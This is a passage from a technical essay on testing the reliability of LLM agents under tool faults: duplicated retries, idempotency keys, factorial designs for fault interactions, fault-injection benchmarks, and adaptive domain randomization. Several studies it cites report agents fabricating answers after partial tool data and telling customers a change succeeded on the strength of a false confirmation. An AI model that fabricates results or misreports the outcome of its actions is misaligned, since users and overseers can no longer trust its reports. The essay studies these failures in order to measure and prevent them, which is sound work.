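One of the three possible sources of the second request is the network, which may deliver a single request twice. The agent then sees an ordinary success and has no reason to react. Li's strongest models all duplicated actions in 74% or 75% of these episodes, because the agent can only guard against duplication before it sends the request.

Client libraries can also repeat a request without reporting it to the agent. LangChain says LangGraph, a framework for running agents as a series of steps, can retry a step that times out if the developer configures a retry policy. By contrast, Composio's *Tool Execution Retries* says that after timeouts, rate limits or server errors, its current software no longer automatically repeats writes that are unsafe to repeat. Li simulated a client that retried requests up to three times after such errors. The share of episodes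 in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the client had often duplicated the write before the model could check anything.

Finally, the agent may send the second request itself, as it does when it checks too early, finds no payment and tries again. A trainer can randomize how often the network duplicates requests and how many times the client library retries, but can't produce the agent's own retry by widening a range, because that retry is the agent's behaviour and not a parameter of the environment.

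A wider range of timeouts only gives the agent more occasions to retry. Suppose 10% of payments time out after the service has charged the card, and the agent retries immediately in 30% of those cases. Then 3% of trips end in a double payment. If the agent learns to check an up-to-date list before retrying, that figure drops to zero even though the simulator hasn't changed. Training could also raise the retry rate. A trainer can, however, control how often the payment has already gone through when the call times out, and how often it is still in progress. Varying those shares would be a sensible addition to ADR, but this is untested.

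In *Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*, a post on Google's developer forum, marcelo7 describes receiving the same tool call with the same arguments twice within milliseconds to seconds. The results included duplicate calendar events. The developer worked around this with a filter that ignored identical calls within about three seconds of each other. The post is one user's account and leaves open whether the model or the API produced the second call. It is evidence that agent actions get duplicated, but it does not mention a timeout.

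Testing guidance may also miss this combination. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* classes timeouts as failures of individual components and duplicate delivery as a breakdown between agents, and it recommends separate tests for the two groups. A team could follow this advice carefully without testing a timeout followed by a duplicate delivery.

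### When a duplicated retry is an interaction

Whether a timeout and a duplicated retry interact depends on what protections are in place. In this example, the agent always retries immediately, and the payment tool accepts every request as new. The next table shows the number of charges.

| What happened to the first request | Network delivers the last request once | Network delivers the last request twice |
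|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, so there was no retry | 1 | 2 |
| It never arrived and timed out | 1 | 2 |
| It charged the card but the reply was lost | 2 | 3 |

Duplicate delivery adds one charge in every row, so the effects of the two faults are additive. A test of duplicate delivery alone would reveal the double payment, and the timeout only changes which request the network duplicates.

The two faults interact if a safeguard works against each one alone but fails when both occur. Suppose the travel software attaches a unique key to its first payment request so that the payment tool can recognize a copy, but the agent leaves the key out of its retry. If the network duplicates the first request, the tool ignores the copy. If the first request never arrives, the retry is the only payment. But if the first request never arrives and the network then duplicates the retry, the tool has no key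 to compare and the customer pays twice.

That example is invented, but Li's results contain a similar one. Checking a list protects the agent when a reply is lost, and a lagging list does no harm if the agent has nothing to check. In the 947 episodes where a reply was lost and the agent checked the list before repeating the action, it created a duplicate 0.8% of the time when the list was current and 13.4% of the time when it lagged. However, the current and lagging lists mostly belonged to different services, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the services.

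### Keys, ledgers and reconciliation

An operation is idempotent if repeating it leaves the same state as performing it once. Setting a booking's status to "paid" is idempotent, but charging a card is not. An idempotency key can make the charge safe to repeat:

1. Before the first attempt, the client creates a key for this particular payment and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the payment request.
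3. The payment service stores the key along with the result.
4. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result and does not charge the card again.

With this protection, a retry leads to a single charge in all three columns of the earlier table. Copies made by the network are also harmless because they carry the same key. The guarantee lasts only as long as the service stores the key, which Liu and colleagues assume is 24 hours in their tests.

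The key must also stay the same between attempts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. If a client recalculated the key after the interval ended, it would get a different one and the service would treat the retry as a new request, so it is safer to save the original. Two intentional, identical purchases within one interval would share a key, and the service would treat the second as a retry.

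Agents use keys well when services accept them. When Li changed the sandbox so that every unsafe write accepted a key, agents supplied one in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still in progress led to a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% led to a duplicate. Both retries in which the agent made up a new key also led to duplicates.

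Keys also worked better than waiting. When requests took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours to complete, a rule of waiting an hour before checking produced exactly one effect per action in 84% of episodes, and episodes took about 50 minutes on average. With keys, the figure was 92%, and episodes took under a minute.

Small changes in wording can still lead an agent to the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave models the valid key for a timed-out request and, in some versions, a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when it was the only key shown. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key 10 times, retried with the invalid key 11 times and left the task unresolved 19 times. Two related models, Sol and Terra, were correct every time. The prompts covered only four synthetic software tasks, so the exact rates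 may not apply to payments.

The bigger obstacle may be that many services don't offer idempotency keys in a standard way. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. MCP's standard labels can mark a tool as idempotent but have no field for a key or for a way to look up an action's status. A tool can still accept a key as an input, but an agent has to learn this separately for each tool.

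An idempotency key prevents a retry from repeating a payment, and an action ledger records what the client was trying to do. The client enters the payment in the ledger before sending the request, marks it as in progress when it sends the request, and marks it as complete when confirmation arrives. If the client crashes partway through, the ledger still shows an unfinished payment when the client restarts.

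The ledger cannot show whether the payment went through, so the client also needs to reconcile its records by querying the payment service. If the charge exists, the client marks the payment as complete and does not send it again. If the service confirms that no charge exists or is pending, the client can safely retry. If the service cannot confirm either, the payment stays unresolved. LangChain's *fault tolerance* guide similarly advises developers to treat a missing confirmation as unknown and check with the provider before they continue or reverse the action.

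### Testing the safeguards separately

In the November 2026 preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, which has not been peer reviewed, Xu tested what happens when an agent's software lacks some of these safeguards. Xu took 96 recorded responses from two language models to 24 constructed cases, then replayed the proposed actions under different faults and configurations. The actions added an alert, created or updated a ticket, or changed the state of a case in a small test database. A separate record showed what had actually happened in the database.

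The ten classes of fault were:

- invalid authorization
- a crash after the software had reserved an action in its ledger
- a crash just before the action took effect
- a lost or delayed reply
- a crash after the action took effect but before the ledger recorded it
- a failure to save evidence of the action
- a failure to mark the action as complete
- a pause or forced stop
- a replayed or duplicated request
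- tampering with the saved evidence

There were four main configurations, and three ablations that each removed part of the full system.

| Configuration | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| B0 | None; actions run even without valid authorization |
| B1 | Rejects invalid authorization |
| B2 | Rejects invalid authorization and keeps durable authorization records and an ordinary log |
| B3 (full system) | Authorization checks, action ledger, idempotency keys, reconciliation and tamper-evident records |
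| A1 | Full system without the ledger and related checks |
| A2 | Full system without reconciliation |
| A3 | Full system without tamper-evident records |

Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and the main counts were identical on both. In 200 comparisons involving a crash after the action or a replayed request, the full system never repeated an action, while each of the three simpler configurations did so 117 times. Each comparison, which Xu calls a "pair", matches the same fault under two configurations rather than combining two faults, so the study does not measure how faults interact.

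Without reconciliation, the system still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine the outcome after a crash in any of 100 cases, while the full system resolved all 100. Removing the ledger and its related checks also caused no duplicates, but the system recovered in only 200 of 300 cases, compared with all 300 for the full system. In another comparison, all 170 completed actions lacked a final ledger entry, though this is almost true by definition without a ledger.

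Reconciliation mattered so much partly because of how this system handles unfinished actions. When it receives a repeated request for an unfinished action, it reports the outcome as uncertain and does not resend the request. In Li's proof, the client keeps sending the same key until the service returns the original result, which prevents a duplicate and establishes the outcome. Keys alone can therefore be enough for recovery if the client retries and the service returns the original result.

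Xu could not confirm from the original trials that replies had been lost and delayed as planned, and therefore ran supplementary trials after seeing the first results. In 100 trials of each configuration, the full system again produced no repeated actions, while each simpler configuration produced 66 repeated actions. Without reconciliation, the outcome remained uncertain in all 100 trials on Linux and in all 99 that ran successfully on Windows.

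The remaining 34 trials for the simpler configurations involved changing a case's state. The database accepted the first request but rejected the second because the case was no longer in the expected starting state. A tool that requires a particular starting state can therefore prevent some duplicates without a key. The count of 66 repeats also overstates the practical harm, since it includes tickets that were updated twice even if their final content is the same.

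The full system had about one-seventh the throughput of the version without safeguards, completing 42 operations per second instead of 319 on Linux and 3 instead of 21 on Windows. Xu did not measure how much each safeguard contributed to the slowdown. The system also did not mark actions as complete when it couldn't save evidence, which left 75 out of 100 such trials unresolved.

The trials reuse a small set of actions, and one author built both the software and the test database. The code and full data are not public. The Windows and Linux runs use the same inputs, so their agreement shows that the software behaves consistently but is not an independent replication. Most importantly for agents, no language model ran during the trials, so the results show what the surrounding software does after an interruption, but not whether an agent would check, retry or carry on as if the action had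 succeeded.

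## Measuring fault interactions in experiments with agents

Testing whether two faults interact requires four groups of runs: one with neither fault, one with only fault A, one with only fault B, and one with both. Statisticians call this a 2 × 2 factorial design and each group a cell. The tasks, the model and the success check stay the same in all four groups.

Let S_0, S_A, S_B and S_AB be the success rates in the four cells. If the losses from the two faults simply add up, S_AB equals S_A + S_B − S_0. The interaction contrast is the difference between the observed rate and this prediction:

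S_AB − S_A − S_B + S_0

A negative contrast means more harm than predicted, and a positive one means less.

In an invented example, an agent books 95% of trips correctly without faults, 85% when payments time out, 85% when the list of charges lags, and 50% with both faults. Each fault alone lowers the rate by 10 percentage points, so adding the two drops predicts a rate of 75% with both. The contrast is 0.50 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0.95 = −0.25, which means the combination causes 25 percentage points more failures than predicted. An experiment with only the fault-free and combined cells would show a 45-point drop, but not how much of it either fault would cause alone.

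### Adding losses or multiplying success rates

The additive prediction fits best if the two faults ruin different trips. If each fault ruins trips independently of the other, some trips will be affected by both but can fail only once, so the expected success rate is S_A × S_B / S_0, which is 76% in the example. A third option is to multiply odds instead of rates, as logistic regression does by default.

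| Success with no fault, A alone, B alone | Additive prediction for both | Multiplicative prediction | Prediction from odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 85%, 85% | 75% | 76% | 63% |
| 95%, 50%, 50% | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| 95%, 40%, 40% | −15% (impossible) | 17% | 2% |

The additive and multiplicative predictions can give opposite directions for the same interaction. If the agent in the middle row succeeded in 15% of trips with both faults, the combination would be less harmful than the additive prediction but more harmful than the multiplicative one.

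The additive contrast suits questions about ADR, because ADR acts on average success and the contrast counts the extra failed trips. The multiplicative contrast is for testing whether one fault changes the agent's chance of surviving the other. Experimenters should choose between them before seeing the results and publish all four rates so that readers can check the alternatives.

### How many runs a contrast needs

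A contrast is noisier than a simple comparison because it combines the sampling errors of four estimates. With n independent runs per cell, its standard error is

√([S_0(1 − S_0) + S_A(1 − S_A) + S_B(1 − S_B) + S_AB(1 − S_AB)] / n)

In the example, the terms in the square brackets add up to 0.5525. With 40 runs per cell, the 95% interval is the contrast ±0.23, or −0.48 to −0.02, which barely excludes zero. With 100 runs per cell, the margin shrinks to ±0.15.

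A small experiment can easily miss even an interaction this large. If the true contrast is −0.25, an experiment with 40 runs per cell has a 57% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero, compared with 92% for 100 runs. For a true contrast of −0.10, an experiment needs more than 400 runs per cell to reach an 80% chance. The result also depends on the choice of scale, since a logistic regression fitted to the example's rates would give an interval for the interaction that includes zero even at 100 runs per cell.

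Agents' results also vary between runs when no fault is injected. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and counted an agent as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as the same model's fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%, but the effects of timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values were within the variation between fault-free runs. If all four cells of a factorial experiment had success rates near 60%, the margin of error on the interaction estimate would be ±0.30 with 40 runs per cell.

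These margins assume independent runs. Twenty tasks run twice usually provide less information than 40 different tasks, because an agent tends to pass or fail the same task both times. Using the same tasks in every cell helps, because a hard task then lowers all four rates and much of its effect cancels out.

Testing every pair of faults takes fewer runs when pairs share cells. Five faults form ten pairs, so the experiment needs one fault-free cell, five cells with one fault and ten with two. At 100 runs per cell, that is 1,600 runs for one model. For comparison, Kraishan's study had 1,920 trials across six models. Ten contrasts with 95% intervals have roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so any interaction found this way should be confirmed with new runs.

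### Faults that never fire

Assigning a run to the cell with both faults doesn't guarantee that both occur. In Kraishan's experiment, the missing tool and the renamed parameter affected specific tools. These faults fired in only 71% and 74% of their trials because the agent never called the affected tool in the rest. If an experimenter combined them and they fired independently, only about 53% of runs would contain both. A contrast of −0.25 among those runs would shrink to −0.13 across the whole cell.

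Kraishan excluded the trials in which the fault never fired. This is reasonable for a single fault but could mislead with two. An agent that gives up after the first fault never reaches the second, so excluding its run would leave mostly runs in which the agent coped with the first fault. It is safer to compare all runs by the faults they were assigned and report how often each fault fired.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) keep all their runs, including the 118 of 2,100 in which the fault never fired. In another 84, a fault meant to return partial data changed nothing, for instance because the original reply had only one row.

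The experimenter also has to decide which call each fault affects. A timeout and a truncation cannot both affect the same call, since a call that times out returns nothing to truncate.

### What ReliabilityBench crosses

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) crossed tool faults with reworded instructions rather than with other tool faults. The agents performed 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The experiment used three levels of rewording and two levels of fault intensity, none and medium. Each agent attempted every task twice under each of the six combinations, for 40 episodes per combination. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both far behind current ones.

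This design could show whether rewording a request makes tool faults more harmful. Gupta reports that Gemini's success rate fell from 96.88% with neither stress to 84.0% with both. With two agents pooled, each cell has 80 episodes. If agents succeeded about 90% of the time in the cells with only one kind of stress, the margin of error on the contrast would be about ±13 percentage points, as large as the whole drop. The two percentages are also hard to interpret because neither corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 40 or 80, and 96.88% is also the paper's average for all unreworded tasks, with and without faults.

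A smaller experiment compared three kinds of fault with a "mixed" profile, using 80 episodes for each. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Fault profile | Success rate | Successful episodes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 79 |
| Partial responses only | 97.5% | 78 |
| Mixed | 96.25% | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 75 |

Gupta concludes that mixed faults "partially cancel" and that variety may help agents adapt, but the agents probably did better on the mixed profile because it had fewer of the most harmful faults. The mixed profile spreads one total fault rate over several types. In the medium preset, 17.5% of calls fail, and timeouts and rate limits each account for a quarter of those failures. Rate limits therefore affect about 4.4% of calls in the mixed profile, compared with 17.5% in the rate-limit profile if it keeps the same total.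 The average of the three single-fault rates is 96.7%, almost exactly the mixed result, which was only two episodes better than the rate-limit result.

Some episodes in the mixed profile contain compound faults. The software applies at most one fault per call, but an episode with five calls has a 21% chance of at least two faults. The results do not separate these episodes from the rest. To test for an interaction, Gupta would have to keep timeouts at 17.5% of calls and add rate limits, so that each fault is as frequent in the combined cell as in its single-fault cell.

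### What AgentChaos means by compound

AgentChaos is a fault-injection tool with eight configurations that its developers call compound. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a paper on the tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues as accepted at ASE 2026, a software engineering conference. According to the tool's documentation, compound faults amplify degradation by up to 86.36%.

AgentChaos alters responses from the language model's API, as Zhou and colleagues note in their study of messages between agents, so its faults are not direct tool failures. For example, it can cut the model's answer to 30% of its length or corrupt the arguments of a tool call before the agent's software reads them.

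There are 65 configurations. Six fault types (error, timeout, empty, truncated, corrupted and wrongly structured responses) can each affect either the text or the tool call. Each of these 12 combinations comes in four patterns: once, on every call, on 30% of calls at random, or on the first three calls. Another nine vary the position of the fault. The remaining eight are compound, and the project's website, AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, describes each one. The last column of the table classifies these eight by the definition of a compound fault used here.

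| Configuration | What it does to the response | Separate faults |
|---|---|---|
| API Degradation | Delays it, then returns an error | Two |
| Content Filter | Removes tool calls and adds a filter message | One cause with two effects |
| Max Tokens | Cuts it short and sets the finish reason to "length" | One cause with two effects |
| Proxy HTML | Replaces it with an HTML error page | One |
| Stale Cache | Repeats the previous response | One |
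| Wrong Entity | Makes the tool arguments ambiguous | One |
| Stale Data | Puts wrong values in the tool arguments | One |
| Slow Response | Delays it without changing the content | One |

Only API Degradation clearly combines two faults. Most of the others are realistic single faults that don't fit the six basic types.

The 86.36% is the drop in MapCoder's success rate from its fault-free level, or S_0 − S_AB in the notation above. MapCoder passes each programming problem through a fixed sequence of planning, coding and debugging. If the figure is in percentage points, as the website's other results are, MapCoder solved at least 86.36% of problems without faults and at most 13.64% with the compound fault. The figure does not measure how much worse the compound fault was than its parts.

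The website nevertheless claims that combinations are "far worse than individual faults". The published maximums do not support this. A single fault early in the run lowered success by up to 83.87%, only 2.5 points less than the worst compound configuration did. Faults on every call lowered it by at most 62.39%, even though they also hit the early calls. The maximums therefore probably come from different benchmarks or average over different groups of faults, so comparisons between them are unreliable.

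MapCoder is also a poor system for detecting amplification on the additive scale. If each of two faults alone removes 84 of 90 points, the additive prediction for the two together is well below zero. The contrast would then be positive even if the agent always failed when both were present.

The website's example of a harmful combination is truncation with a wrong finish reason. A contrast for this pair needs a run in which only the finish reason changes, and none of the six basic fault types does that. The two changes might offset each other, because the finish reason "length" correctly indicates that the response was cut off, so software that checks the finish reason could notice a truncation it would otherwise miss.

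API Degradation is more promising. The configurations include an error alone and a delay alone (Slow Response), so with the fault-free runs they cover all four cells. If the delays have the same length and affect the same calls, the raw results may already contain a valid contrast, but the public summary gives only the maximum across the compound configurations.

### Why benchmarks inject one fault per run

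Most benchmarks inject only one fault per run, usually so that any change in the agent's behaviour can be attributed to that fault. AgentRobustBench, for example, replaces only the first tool result. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response during a normal run, then runs the agent again with exactly one response changed. Calls that match the first run receive the recorded replies, so a difference in behaviour can be traced to the fault. Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 of their 120 scenarios, and every pass or fail result was the same.

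The method also lets a developer test a fix against the identical fault. For the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised the number of timeout scenarios passed from as few as 3 out of 10 to all 10, but the agent still passed only 3 or 4 of the 10 scenarios with stale data. A retry doesn't help when the tool returns the same outdated value again. Mazumder and Lia say they did not evaluate compound or cascading failures.

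Attribution is a good reason to include single-fault cells, but not to leave out combined-fault cells. A factorial experiment includes both, so it measures each fault's separate effect as well as the interaction. However, when an individual run in the combined cell fails, researchers can't attribute the failure to one fault.

That loss matters more when the benchmark tests diagnosis. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 recorded runs from five systems, with ten fault types and fault-free controls. The task is to identify the fault's type and location from the record. A run with a second fault would have two correct answers, and the scoring would have to handle a diagnosis that included only one.

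Another reason is to keep the task solvable. Each of Kraishan's faults fired once and later calls worked normally, so the agent could always recover. A second fault could prevent recovery, for example by disabling the only alternative tool. Kraishan also describes ToolMaze, a benchmark that crosses visible and silent faults with temporary and permanent ones. This design is factorial, but both factors are properties of a single fault.

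Kaynar and colleagues chose one target call in each of their 30 tasks, so that the fault occurred at the same point for every model. They ran each task without faults and then once for each compatible fault type, with three repetitions. The agents' responses varied widely by fault type. When a tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, while 78.1% of runs with a denied permission ended in an honest report of failure or no answer.

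These results give some reason to expect that one fault can make another either more or less harmful. An agent that is denied access to a file might switch to a source that returns only half the data, and then fabricate an answer where it would otherwise have reported the problem. But a visible error can also make another fault easier to catch. Kaynar and colleagues tested a second model that monitors the agent and intervenes only after an error appears. It never intervened in 224 of 324 runs with partial data, because partial data produces no error message. A visible fault elsewhere in the episode would have activated the monitor, which might then have caught some of the fabricated answers. Nobody has tested either combination of faults.

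Tools for testing how faults interact already exist. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, a guide to test software for agents, explains how to apply faults to several tools in the same test case. The experimental design also has a precedent in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), which examined an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The study switched a translation model, compiler feedback and search on and off in all eight combinations to measure how they interact. The same design could be used with faults in place of these aids. A search found no study that tests two tool faults in all combinations, though it may have missed one.

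### The same failure with different evidence

Even a well-measured contrast doesn't explain why the agent failed. Suppose two runs both had a payment timeout and a lagging list of charges, and the customer was charged twice in each. One agent retried without checking the list. The other checked it, didn't see the first charge because of the lag, and retried. Both runs count as failures in the combined cell, but only the second failure involved the lag.

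*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, with 1,191 faulted runs in total. In one type of fault, the tool confirms a change to a flight reservation but leaves the reservation as it was. The agent can discover the error by reading the reservation again. In the paper's terms, the agent has adopted the fault if it instead relies on the false confirmation, for instance by telling the customer that the flight has changed.

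They analysed 141 runs with this fault, and the agent adopted it in 101 of them:

| When the agent saw evidence against the confirmation | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|
| Before it first used the false information | 17 |
| After it first used the false information | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The agent relied on the false confirmation after seeing evidence against it in only 17 of the 101 runs. Two models relied on the confirmation in every run, but one never saw any contrary evidence, and the other saw it in time in only 2 of 25 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs. All the models faced the same fault and could run the same checks, but the agents decided whether and when to check.

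Small changes to the environment had large effects. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

Another comparison by He and colleagues comes close to a compound fault. They made the reservation record agree with the false confirmation, so the agent received two false replies instead of one, and adoption rose from 47 out of 56 runs to all 56. The other two cells of a factorial design can be filled in by reasoning. If the change had really gone through, there would be no false confirmation to adopt, and a record showing the change would be correct, so adoption would be zero in both cells. The contrast is therefore 9 out of 56, or 16 percentage points of extra adoption, because the second false reply does harm only in combination with the first.

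This is an interaction, but it reveals little about the agents' skill, because the second fault removed the evidence they needed. More training on that combination might make an agent more cautious about all confirmations, but could not teach it to recognize false ones.

An experiment that crosses payment timeouts with a lagging list should therefore record, for each run, whether the agent checked the list and what it showed. If the extra double payments come from agents that never checked, training may help. If they come from agents that relied on an outdated list, an idempotency key or a more current list is the better remedy.

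## Widening several fault ranges together

A factorial experiment shows an interaction after training has ended. For the ranges to adjust to interactions during training, ADR has to test or sample the severities differently. Roboticists have tried several such changes on physical parameters. For language-model agents with failing tools, the schemes below are untested proposals, except for one training environment that controls whether each episode has a solution.

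To compare the schemes, consider the earlier two-fault example, in which the agent fails whenever both severities exceed 0.6, succeeds otherwise, and does not learn from its failures. With a threshold of 0.8, ADR widened both ranges to 0.75 before it stopped.

### Testing pairs of boundaries

A pair test fixes two severities at their bounds and draws the others from their current ranges. In the example, the agent passes every pair test until both bounds exceed 0.6, then fails every one. If the bounds move in steps of 0.02, pair tests reveal the interaction at 0.62, where the agent still passes 97% of single-boundary tests.

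The pseudocode below adds pair tests to Akkaya and colleagues' published algorithm. It applies to severities whose lower bounds stay at zero. A bound may widen only if the agent has also passed the tests that pair that bound with each of the others.

```
upper bounds φ[i] start at 0; cleared[i,j] = false for every pair

for each episode:
    draw every severity λ[i] uniformly between 0 and φ[i]
    choose an episode type at random:
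        single test:  pick i;        set λ[i] = φ[i]
        pair test:    pick i and j;  set λ[i] = φ[i], λ[j] = φ[j]
        ordinary:     change nothing
    run the episode and train on it
    after a single test, add the score to S[i]
    after a pair test, add the score to P[i,j]

    if P[i,j] holds m2 scores:
        cleared[i,j] = (average of P[i,j] ≥ t_pair)
        empty P[i,j]

    if S[i] holds m scores:
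        if average of S[i] ≥ t_H and cleared[i,j] for every j ≠ i:
            φ[i] = φ[i] + Δ
        else if average of S[i] ≤ t_L:
            φ[i] = max(0, φ[i] − Δ)
        if φ[i] moved:
            for every j ≠ i: cleared[i,j] = false, empty P[i,j]
        empty S[i]
```

The last step discards old pair results because they describe a bound that has since moved.

The cost depends mostly on the number of parameters:

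| Bounds fixed at once | Ten parameters, lower and upper bounds | Five severities, upper bounds only |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 tests | 5 tests |
| Two | 180 tests | 10 tests |
| Three | 960 tests | 10 tests |

With 240 scores per buffer, one pass over all the pairs takes 43,200 episodes for ten parameters and 2,400 for the five tool faults. Covering arrays, which combine many pairs in each test, could reduce the number of episodes.

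Smaller buffers would also help, and they are reasonable here because an interaction has a much larger effect in a pair test. Suppose the agent must succeed in at least 16 of 20 episodes for each pair. A pair whose interaction cuts success to 50% would pass only 0.6% of the time. A harmless pair with 90% success would fail about 4% of the time, which only delays the widening until the next test. Testing ten pairs would take 200 episodes.

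A failed pair test also blocks both bounds, so chance no longer decides which of the two ranges gets stuck.

Pair tests still dilute failures that need three faults, but less than before. A pair test fixes two of the three, so it fails only if the third exceeds 0.6. This would happen in 40% of tests at the full range, which is enough to stop the widening at 0.75. In general, if a failure needs k faults and the test fixes t of them, the test fails with probability q^(k−t), where q is the chance that one randomly drawn severity exceeds 0.6. If the failure needs four faults, a pair test fails only 16% of the time at the full range, so the widening continues.

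Pair tests do little to help test a specific sequence of faults. If 10% of calls time out and 10% of requests arrive twice, a timeout on the payment call followed by a duplicated retry occurs in 1% of pair tests, compared with 0.5% of single tests. To test this sequence properly, the harness has to place the timeout on the payment call and the duplication on its retry, rather than just raise the two rates.

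Testing only the upper bounds also misses combinations of a high value and a low one. Suppose the list of charges lags by up to three minutes, and the client waits up to five minutes before it reports a timeout. If both are at their maximum, the charge is already on the list when the agent checks. The harmful combination is a long lag and a short wait, so the tests have to include the lower bound of the wait. Testing every pair of the five severities at both bounds takes 40 combinations.

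The most serious problem is that both ranges can stop widening after a pair fails. In the example, they stay near 0.62, so the box covers only 38% of the square, although the agent can handle 84% of it. This is a good place to pause if the agent can learn the combination, because the pair tests then give it steady practice on the mildest version it fails. But if the combination is impossible, the agent never trains on severe timeouts.

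### One severity scale for all faults

An option that needs far fewer scores is to use a single scale, s, that runs from 0 to 1 and sets every upper bound to s times its maximum. The only decision is how to adjust s, so a buffer of 240 scores is enough for any number of faults.

Shared scales are common in robotics, and ADEPT's 50 increments are one example. *LUCID* (2026) describes a method for learning robot skills from human videos in which one scale controls all the adaptive randomization. Each of many parallel simulations has a difficulty between 0 and 10 that rises after a success and falls after a failure, and the scale is the average difficulty divided by ten. In *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all the ranges also expand together, starting once the success rate in evaluations is high enough.

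Whether a shared scale detects interactions depends on how the trainer measures success. A corner test, which sets every severity to its upper bound at once, fails in the two-fault example as soon as s passes 0.6. But if the trainer measures average success over the whole range, the rate is still 84% at full scale, so the widening never stops. A scheme like the one in *LUCID* would also miss the interaction. If each success or failure moves the difficulty by one level, the scale keeps rising as long as more than half of the episodes succeed.

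The corner test becomes too strict as more faults are added. Five faults that each ruin 10% of trips leave a success rate of 0.9^5, or 59%, even if they don't interact. A failed test also doesn't show which pair of faults caused the failure, and it stops every range from widening. If only timeouts and duplicates interact, stopping all five severities at 0.62 limits training to 9% of the possible combinations, though the agent could handle 84%.

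The corner of the box moves along one diagonal, so the corner test misses the failure caused by a long lag and a short wait. Ordinary episodes still include that combination, since the severities vary independently within the box, but failures there don't change the scale. Separate scales avoid some of these problems. In the wheeled-legged robot project described earlier, Zhao and colleagues keep a separate level for each command axis and take 30% of their samples from the newly widened edges and 70% from the range the robot has already mastered.

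The corner test may be most useful as a first screen. If milder faults are never worse than severe ones, an agent that passes with all five faults at their bounds would also pass every pair test. The trainer then only needs to test pairs when the corner test fails.

### Training on a region instead of a box

A box forces the trainer to choose between severe timeouts and severe duplicates. A region can allow either one without allowing both.

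One simple region limits the total severity. In the two-fault example, a limit of 1.2 excludes every failing combination and still covers 68% of the square. The best box without failures covers 60%. The limit can also adapt, as ADR's bounds do. The trainer draws test episodes from the line where the two severities add up to the current limit, c, and raises c while enough of them succeed. Once c passes 1.2, the share of these tests that fail is

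(c − 1.2) / (2 − c)

This reaches 20% at c = 1.33, where the region covers 78% of the square. The table compares the schemes on the same example, all with a threshold of 0.8.

| Scheme | Widening stops at | Share of the square covered | Ordinary episodes that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, single-boundary tests | 0.75 for both severities | 56% | 4% |
| Pair tests | 0.62 for both severities | 38% | 0.1% |
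| Shared scale, corner test | 0.62 for both severities | 38% | 0.1% |
| Shared scale, average success | 1 for both severities | 100% | 16% |
| Limit on total severity | A total of 1.33 | 78% | 1.1% |
| Region that fits the failures exactly | The edges of the failing corner | 84% | 0% |

The limit works well here partly because the example has only two severities. With five, limiting the total to 1.33 would allow just 3.5% of all combinations, since several mild faults can add up to as much as two severe ones. It is better to limit only the pairs that fail their pair tests.

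Several boxes can also be combined to form a region. *DeXtreme* (2022), a project that trained a robot hand to turn a cube, lists the failure to model the joint distribution as a disadvantage of ADR. It partly addresses this by keeping several independent sets of parameter ranges, so that different sets can reach different extremes. In the two-fault example, one box could allow any timeout severity with duplicates up to 0.6, and the other could allow any level of duplicates with timeout severity up to 0.6. Together they would cover exactly the 84% of the square that the agent can handle. This only works if the boxes develop differently. If chance decides which range gets stuck, two boxes end up with the same shape half the time. With four boxes, both shapes appear 87.5% of the time.

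A more flexible method is to fit a model that predicts the success rate from all the severities, and to train wherever the prediction is at least, say, 80%. Training episodes already supply the data, since each has a set of severities and a result. A logistic regression with a separate term for each fault draws a straight boundary, so it can only limit a weighted sum of the severities. Adding the product of two severities lets the boundary curve to exclude combinations of faults that are especially hard together. The trainer also has to keep running some episodes outside the region, because otherwise the model would have no data showing that the agent has improved there.

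*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* uses a similar region, but after training. A robot inserts gears without seeing them, so it can tolerate only limited error in its estimate of each gear's position. Before it tries, a planner checks whether the gear's likely positions fall within a region where the predicted return is high enough and where training included enough examples to make that prediction trustworthy. If too few of the likely positions qualify, the robot takes a closer look first. The researchers had to set the thresholds by hand. Similarly, a travel agent could ask a person for help when its recent tool calls suggest conditions outside its trained region.

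Regions also need a different measure of progress. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), which trains on the DeXtreme cube task with ADR, still reports the average log width of the ranges. In the two-fault example, that measure is 0 for the square with or without its failing corner, because both severities run from 0 to 1 in either case. The logarithm of the region's area, divided by the number of severities, falls from 0 to −0.09 when the corner is removed.

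### Learning a joint distribution

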